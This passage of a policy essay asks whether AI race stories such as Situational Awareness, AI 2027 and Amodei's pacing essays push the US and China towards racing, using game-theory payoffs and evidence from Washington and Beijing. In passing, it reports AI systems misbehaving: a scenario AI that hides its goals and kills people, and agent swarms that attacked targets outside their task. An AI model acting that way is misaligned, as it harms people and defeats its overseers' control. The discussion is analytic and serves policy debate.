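Private spending plans have since weakened another of the essay's arguments. It suggests that if AGI costs as much as Aschenbrenner expects, only a government could pay for it, so a country that didn't see AI as a security matter would reach AGI much later. Companies have now promised spending on the scale of the Apollo programme for Stargate alone, without a national emergency to prompt them.

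Sears's cases also can't show that talk of national security caused the failures. Atomic bombs gave their owners power over other countries, but the chemicals that damage the ozone layer did not. Governments may therefore have found it easier to cooperate over ozone, and that may be why appeals to humanity succeeded. If so, AI is more like the bomb, and describing it differently would help less than the essay's author hopes. The author also argued that a national security story is dangerous "definitionally", because Sears defines failure to include leaving the threat in place. A commenter replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition, and the author conceded that the wording was poor.

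The same commenter was moving towards Aschenbrenner's side for political reasons. He thought national security officials might be the only people able to get a Republican administration to take AI seriously. The author replied, correctly, that the poor prospects for cooperation don't make the national security approach any safer. But that leaves the practical problem of how to warn a government that listens mainly to warnings about rivals.

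### A future that seems settled

Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, made a related objection to *AI 2027* that has little to do with China. In Reboot's interview *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she says the scenario makes its events seem almost inevitable, since one development leads smoothly to the next and the authors stress their skill at forecasting. She found little in it about what readers could do to change the outcome. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the scenario depressing.

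Some predictions have no effect on what they predict, such as guesses about who would become pope, an example Huang's interviewer gives. Huang gives venture capital as an example of predictions that do have an effect. Investors fund a technology because everyone expects it to succeed, and their money helps it succeed. Forecasts about AI are closer to the venture capital example, because their readers include people who build, fund and regulate AI.

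Fatalism could therefore encourage a race even without hawkish officials. An engineer who thinks superintelligence will arrive on schedule whatever anyone does has little reason to argue for a delay, and a diplomat who expects talks to fail may not try very hard. *AI 2027* does give people a choice, but Huang finds it bleak because humanity's fate depends on whether a committee of ten votes 6–4 or 4–6, a difference of two people's votes.

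The interviewer in Reboot adds that analysts who start by assuming another country wants to escalate can make almost anything it does fit that assumption. China's restrictions on imports of Nvidia's H20 chip suggest that Beijing isn't desperate for compute, but a suspicious analyst could see even these as preparation for a long contest.

### When a belief changes the choice

A made-up example shows when officials' beliefs about a rival matter. Two countries each choose to race or hold back. The payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Each country gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races.

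Let *p* be the officials' estimate of the chance that the rival races. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is below one half. If officials put *p* at 0.4, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2. If a story raises their estimate to 0.6, holding back is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so they race. A rival with the same payoffs sees this and races too, as the story predicted. Each country ends up with 1, when both could have had 4 by holding back.

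If racing alone is instead worth 5 points, racing is worth one point more than holding back, whatever the rival does. Officials race even if they are sure the rival won't, so a story that changes only their view of the rival doesn't change what they do. Game theorists call this case a prisoner's dilemma and the earlier one, where racing alone is worth 3, a stag hunt. People who disagree about whether race stories are dangerous often disagree about which of the two games America and China are playing.

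Stories can also change what officials think each outcome is worth, which moves the point at which they start to race:

| What officials come to believe | Change in the example | Holding back is better if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | None | 1/2 |
| The winner may lose control of its AI | Racing alone falls from 3 to 2 | 2/3 |
| A rival's victory would be worse than they had thought | Holding back alone falls from 0 to −1 | 1/3 |
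| The winner may lose control, and a rival's victory would be worse | Both changes | 1/2 |
| Winning brings lasting dominance | Racing alone rises from 3 to 5 | Never better |
| If both race, the result is as bad as being left behind | Mutual racing falls from 1 to 0 | 1 |

Readers who accept Aschenbrenner's argument will think China more likely to race, an American victory more valuable and a Chinese victory more terrible, all of which are reasons for the United States to race. He also warns that people could lose control of AI, but mainly as a reason to want a longer lead. *Against Aschenbrenner* uses the same claims to argue for restraint. If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, a rival that saw it coming might attack first, so a country that raced alone could be at war before it had gained any advantage.

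*AI 2027* gives readers stronger reasons both to race and to hold back. China steals a model and pools its AI companies' resources, which makes a reader more suspicious of China. In the race ending, the winner's AI kills Americans and Chinese alike, which makes winning look worse. Suppose a reader finishes with *p* at 0.6 and now values racing alone at 2. Holding back is then worth 1.6 and racing 1.4, so the reader prefers to hold back despite being more suspicious. But if the story also convinces the reader that being left behind is worth −1, the value of holding back falls to 1.0 and the reader prefers to race.

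That last change is a realistic danger. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the Soviet Union was worse than risking nuclear war. The three fear that officials could similarly accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

Whether a story encourages the race also depends a lot on which parts officials remember. They already know how to respond to a theft or a shrinking lead with tighter security, more money and tougher export controls. A model that hides its goals is much less familiar, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An official who dismissed the parts of *AI 2027* that sound like science fiction could still take its account of Chinese espionage seriously.

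### Good intentions, and whether silence would help

Kokotajlo and his co-authors deny in a footnote to *AI 2027* that they are trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and say they hope the events they describe don't happen. This is a good answer to a charge of bad faith, but the objection is about effects, and a sincere warning can help cause what it warns about, as when a depositor who warns his friends about a bank helps to ruin it. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, the critic SE Gyges replies that people broadly treat the scenario as a recommendation, and see it as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe AI. SE Gyges supports this mainly with an interview given by one politician, which is thin evidence for a claim about readers in general. Aschenbrenner can rely less on the distinction between forecast and advice, because he gives plenty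 of advice along with his forecast.

Kokotajlo told Huang that he didn't expect the scenario to influence events very much. She thinks he probably underrates his influence, and the early response supports her view. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks, and members of the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. If he is right that the scenario has too little influence to encourage a race, it probably can't discourage one either, which is awkward for someone who hopes to prevent a disaster.

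A stronger reply is that silence wouldn't remove the incentive to race. If Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had published nothing, companies would still make money from better AI, armies would still want it, and China would still have lost access to the best American chips. This reply defeats the objection if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but not if it is a stag hunt, in which both countries would prefer to hold back and each races only because it suspects the other will. In that case, a story that adds to the suspicion makes a race more likely.

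The reply also relies on a false choice between telling a race story and saying nothing. Cotra and Gwern had already described disasters just as large in which no foreign government does anything. Leaving China out of a story set in 2027 would make it less realistic, but a writer could include China without making a Chinese theft the turning point.

Hanania recommends that AI companies quietly improve their security in case China tries to steal from them, and that nobody make much of the national security side. He also sees possible benefits in a more openly cooperative approach, and thinks China might be easier to reach an agreement with than most people suppose. The security work would be hard to keep quiet, at least if the companies need the guarded sites and security clearances that Aschenbrenner describes. Keeping it quiet would also leave the decisions to very few people. Officials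 could still race in secret, and outsiders wouldn't be able to tell them to stop. According to Huang in Reboot, Kokotajlo prefers a broad public conversation because he doesn't believe there are any "adults in the room".

### The extinction ending and the way out

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the race kills nearly everyone, which is about as strong a warning against racing as a story can give. China's AI helps cause the disaster and China's people die in it too, so a reader can't easily conclude that America should have gone faster. The other ending weakens the warning, because America slows down for about three months, goes back to racing, and comes to control a world government. A reader who finds this ending convincing might decide that racing works as long as the leader stops briefly at the right moment. Max Harms, writing for MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), calls the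 slowdown ending an exercise in hope. He approves of such exercises but thinks writers need to label them clearly.

*AI 2040* goes further towards answering the objection because it gives both governments an alternative to racing. In the example, a country that expects the plan's inspectors to catch it has less to gain by racing alone. If that gain falls from 5 to 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Inspectors can also confirm that the other side is holding back, which lowers *p*. Neither effect requires the governments to trust each other.

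However, *AI 2040* appeared 15 months after *AI 2027*. Huang asked why the story hadn't been held back and published with the recommendations. According to her, Kokotajlo said recommendations would make more sense to people who already understood where AI was heading by default. That is reasonable for people who read both, but many who remember the stolen model in *AI 2027* will never read the plan for a treaty in *AI 2040*. Those who do will find a branch in which China signs and then hides half a million chips' worth of compute. *AI 2040* includes this branch to show that the treaty can survive cheating, but a suspicious reader could take it as proof that China would cheat.

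American officials can test without a treaty whether Beijing would respond to restraint. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. They suggest similarly sharing solutions to AI alignment, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing them would also signal that America doesn't want a race. It might be riskier than sharing information about the links was, because a method that makes an AI reliably follow instructions also makes it more useful to an army.

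## How Washington, the AI companies and Beijing used the idea of a race

American companies and officials were warning about an AI race with China seven years before Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. A politician who talks about beating China may never have heard of that essay or of *AI 2027*. Showing that a story had influence requires evidence that someone read it and then thought or acted differently, and very little such evidence is public.

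### The race before the stories

In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles took notice immediately. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by a publication on AI policy, describes what people have used the Chinese threat to ask for since then:

| Year | Who invoked the race | What they wanted |
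|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, talking to intelligence officials | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, testifying to the Senate | No rules that would hold back American work on facial recognition and similar technology |
| 2019 | Defense Secretary Mark Esper | Technology companies' help with military AI |
| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, under Eric Schmidt | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls |
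| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | The defeat of SB 1047, a California bill that required safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in comments on President Trump's AI plan | Faster datacentre construction and looser copyright rules |

Altman told the officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one of them later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites it to support limits on chip exports, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

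The investigation draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent of his doubts about the race. Transformer also discloses that its main funder supported some of the Washington research groups discussed in the investigation. But most of the statements it quotes are public, and Transformer accepts that some of the speakers sincerely believe in the race.

The idea of a race affected US policy before it appeared in the best-known scenarios. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and the United States imposed export controls on chips in October 2022. The publication Transformer connects those controls to a small group of officials who had worked together earlier. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, now heads national security policy at Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*,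 he distinguishes the race to build the best models from the races to spread them around the world and to put them to use.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, three more specific ideas became popular among American policymakers: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Aschenbrenner and others argued for all three, and Transformer treats him as one advocate among many.

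The Trump administration talks about winning just as much, but some of its officials mean something else by it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, defines winning as the world running on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. An official can therefore want to win the race while rejecting the main premise of *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*.

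### An argument against rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) studies how people use the race to oppose regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. The belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by going faster will last, that the rules slow companies down substantially, and that the extra speed does more for national security than the rules would. Abiri rejects all three and argues that if each country drops its rules to keep up with the other, both become less safe.

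His evidence against a lasting lead is weaker than it looks. He cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models on performance rankings, from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. But percentage gaps on those rankings mean little, and the American lead has been fairly steady when measured in months. China soon matches each American model, but by then American companies usually have a better one.

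His doubt about the second assumption is more convincing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025), by a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimates that America has ten times China's compute, which gives it a lead of one to two years. It argues that safety rules would slow America too little to matter by comparison. A rule that slowed American progress by 2%, for example, would set it back about a week a year. The same reasoning doesn't cover a rule that stops development for six months.

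Warnings about losing to China don't always decide American AI policy. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. But in 2025 Congress didn't enact a ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though the ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race. California's governor did veto SB 1047, which opponents had said would let China take the lead, but the veto followed a lobbying campaign, and it's unclear which of the lobbyists' arguments mattered.

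Abiri, a legal scholar, also cites *AI 2027* to illustrate how stolen weights can wipe out a safety advantage and how a race leaves less time for arms control. Abiri uses the scenario to argue for stronger rules, which is a small but documented example of its influence.

### The commission and the Manhattan Project

A story's influence can count as shown if a person or document acknowledges the story. Influence is plausible if someone who knew the story, or had close contact with its authors, acted in a way that fits it. If only the dates fit, the match counts as a coincidence in timing until someone finds more evidence.

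In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted a similar project five months earlier, also comparing it to the Manhattan Project and naming China as the rival. These similarities suggest that the two may be connected.

No public evidence shows that *Situational Awareness* influenced the commission, however. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was already familiar, and Altman had used it with intelligence officials in 2017. The commission's job is to advise Congress on China, so it would have considered Chinese competition without the essay. Some commissioners or their staff may well have read it, since it was widely discussed that summer. But unless one of them says it influenced their work, or a draft turns up that relies on it, this case is only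 a coincidence in timing.

### What the Vice President took from *AI 2027*

Among government officials, Vice President JD Vance is the best-documented reader of Kokotajlo's paper. He said he had read it in a 2025 interview on Ross Douthat's podcast, where Kokotajlo had been an earlier guest. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

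One critic of *AI 2027* considers Vance's reaction proof that the scenario failed. If it was meant to get readers to consider a pause, the critic argues, Vance should have come away worried about the AI, but he worried about China instead. The critic attributes this to how much of the plot is about the rivalry. In both endings, Chinese AI is misaligned and only American AI may turn out safe, so a reader can easily conclude that safety and American victory are the same thing.

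Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from Vance's answer, arguing that he would have raised China whatever he had read, because American policymakers had thought about most new technologies as contests with China for a decade. This reader found it remarkable that a vice president took the question of a pause seriously at all, and thought his doubt about whether China would join was reasonable. The critic replied that policymakers will never choose a pause if the alternative is beating China.

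Vance's concern about China can't have come from *AI 2027*, because he expressed it before the scenario was published. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before publication, he warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies. It is harder to tell whether the scenario influenced his openness to a pause, because Douthat raised the subject and Vance made no commitment.

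Vance's answer also leaves out part of the plot. He asked whether China would refuse to pause, but in the race ending China offers a treaty to pause and the American President turns it down. If the scenario had strongly shaped his view of China, he might have remembered that. He certainly read *AI 2027*, and it plausibly made him take loss of control more seriously, but there is no sign that it made him keener to race.

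### How much of a lead can a country spend?

AI companies have begun to write scenarios of their own. In May 2026, Anthropic published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, and it warned of an authoritarian victory achieved with American computing power. *AI 2027* had invited the company to describe the future it was aiming for as a scenario, and may have influenced its choice of form. Anthropic already held the view it expressed there. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models in early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that export controls had become "even more existentially important". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, quoted the line when it interviewed him.

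In September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

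Under his three-step plan, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, but not to stop training them.

The size of the lead over China limits the second step. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. This is the lead-and-delay calculation again, with American companies as a group in the lead.

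There is a good case for this limit. If a Chinese project takes the lead and is no more careful than the American ones were, the slowdown has moved the danger to another country without reducing it. If the Chinese AI turns out to be controllable, Amodei expects that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. His rule also permits more caution than Sacks's view does. 80,000 Hours quotes Sacks as saying that America is six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". He treats that lead as too small to give up. Amodei would let companies use those months to work on safety.

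Amodei writes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead is only about seven months. Using up the whole lead would not give American companies that extra year, so they would need a bigger lead or slower progress in China. He therefore asks for the third step and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, tighter limits on chips and better protection against theft and distillation.

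Qian doubts that any lead would be enough. Amodei wants America's lead to be as large as possible so that the country has room to slow down. People Qian met in Washington told her the same, but couldn't say how large the lead should be. Without a target size, there is always a reason to extend the lead further, so the slowdown never happens.

She thinks the obstacle is mainly psychological. Chinese models have stayed months behind, but people who fear losing bring up other Chinese strengths, such as talent, electricity and data. On talent, she answers that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Chinese and American companies train largely on the same internet data, most of it Western.

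Judging from one visitor's conversations, her criticism describes Washington well, but Amodei has a partial answer, because nobody knows the lead exactly. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all. An official who thinks the lead is seven months, give or take three, can safely delay for only four, so a bigger lead does allow a longer delay. That uncertainty doesn't excuse the failure to say how long the delay would be. An official could say in advance, for example, that America will delay for six months if it estimates its lead at ten.

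### If China slows down too

Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese companies would maintain their pace if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they would probably slow down too, because they save effort by following American companies closely. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later.

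If American companies start seven months ahead and work at half speed for a year, they make six months of ordinary progress. If China makes twelve months of progress in that year, the lead shrinks to one month. If China slows by a quarter because it has less to copy, it makes nine months of progress and the lead shrinks to only four months. If China slows by half, as the American companies did, America keeps its full seven-month lead.

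The article considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government limits the resources companies can use, such as compute. IFP estimates that America's 16-to-1 advantage in compute accounts for 13 months of its lead. If so, each of the four doublings in that advantage adds a little over three months, and American companies could give up half their compute and lose only about three months of their lead.

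In the other kind, companies keep developing models but wait longer before releasing them. Chinese companies then have to wait longer to copy them, so the lead may not shrink. But the article accepts that delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of AI's abilities, and the delay would do little about an AI like Agent-4, which is already dangerous inside the company that built it.

Better protection against copying complicates the argument. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning and says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. If that works, China should fall further behind, giving America more time. But if China stopped relying on American models, an American slowdown would also slow China less. The evidence for the article's view is therefore strongest for the near future, while Chinese companies still depend heavily on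 American work.

### Replies to Amodei

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, grants that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that "lead" is too vague to base a policy on. America could have the best model while China has more AI in its factories, and neither fact shows which country would win a war. Even with a better model, a country needs minerals, factories and trained engineers to produce drones. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself in his essay by warning that AI may escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. The contradiction is only partial, because Amodei does mention that China's projects would run alignment risks.

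Bauschard worries more about how Chinese leaders would react to a big American lead. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if they thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late. Amodei wants the largest possible lead so that America can be careful without falling behind, but if the report is right, a large enough lead could start a war.

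Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want the leading company to set the pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position gains if its rivals have to slow down, and also if Chinese competitors can't buy chips. This is a good reason to have governments make the rules, but it doesn't settle how much of a lead a government can safely give up.

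Other critics thought Amodei's plan went too far. Trump opposed a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he still rejected a pause, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he proposed a law that might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Representative Greg Casar replied that only a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control would be enough.

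In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Amodei now answers the objection about China by saying America has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. A seven-month lead easily covers one 90-day wait, but the wait would apply to each new model, so two generations a year would use up about six months of it if China didn't wait as well.

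*Situational Awareness* discussed using a lead for safety work two years before Amodei's essay, but he attributes his change of mind to two events. Transformer reports that he credited a draft from the research organisation RAND for his 2024 strategy, in which democracies would advance quickly together while keeping the best chips from their rivals. The stories could plausibly have influenced him, since he works in the same small field as the people who wrote them, but nobody has shown that they did. Anthropic also talks about a race constantly and still delayed a model, which counts against the idea that people who talk about a race always speed up.

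### What reached China

Chinese readers heard about *AI 2027* within a day of its publication. A search of Chinese-language platforms, mostly covering the first few days, found nine articles, videos and discussions. The most prominent article appeared on the mainstream news sites Sina Finance and The Paper. It gave a timeline of eight events, from the world's most expensive AI in 2025 to Agent-5's rise in December 2027, and left out everything about China.

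Others made similar cuts. Someone posted only the opening parts of an interview with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander on the video site Bilibili, leaving out a later section called "Race with China". A blogger who called the scenario a science fiction article kept the parts about the stolen model and Taiwan, but only 24 people had viewed the post two weeks later. The *AI 2027* website, which includes the story of a coup against the Communist Party, remained accessible in China without special software.

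A discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had a much bigger audience, with about 155,000 views. Many commenters complained that the scenario was biased against China. Some mentioned Aschenbrenner, who had hoped for more American readers than Chinese. A few said their government should take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States. These last comments are the closest on record to the reaction that critics of race stories fear, but they come from anonymous members of the public.

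It is hard to infer much about the Chinese government from this. Nobody outside knows whether officials ordered the cuts or, as seems more likely, writers and editors made them to stay out of trouble. The website may have stayed open because Beijing didn't yet regard superintelligence as a security matter, or only because too few people visited for the censors to bother. Officials could read *AI 2027* in English. The scenario reached some Chinese readers, but there is no evidence that it influenced a decision in Beijing.

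There is slightly better evidence that American policy documents have an effect in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety measures. This is a single secondhand remark, so the influence is plausible at best. It also concerns a government plan, which Chinese officials have more reason to take seriously than a story.

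Beijing's response to Amodei is the clearest case, because Chinese officials named the essay they were answering. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI". The Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted three Chinese researchers in support. One, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei called for restrictions to hold China back while admitting that he would eventually need its cooperation. Another, Liu Shaoshan, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

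The essay clearly influenced Beijing's statements but may not have changed its actions. Chinese officials had objected to American chip controls for years and would probably have done so again whatever Amodei wrote. But his third step depends on China's cooperation, and by asking for tighter chip controls in the same essay he gave Beijing an easy reason to refuse.
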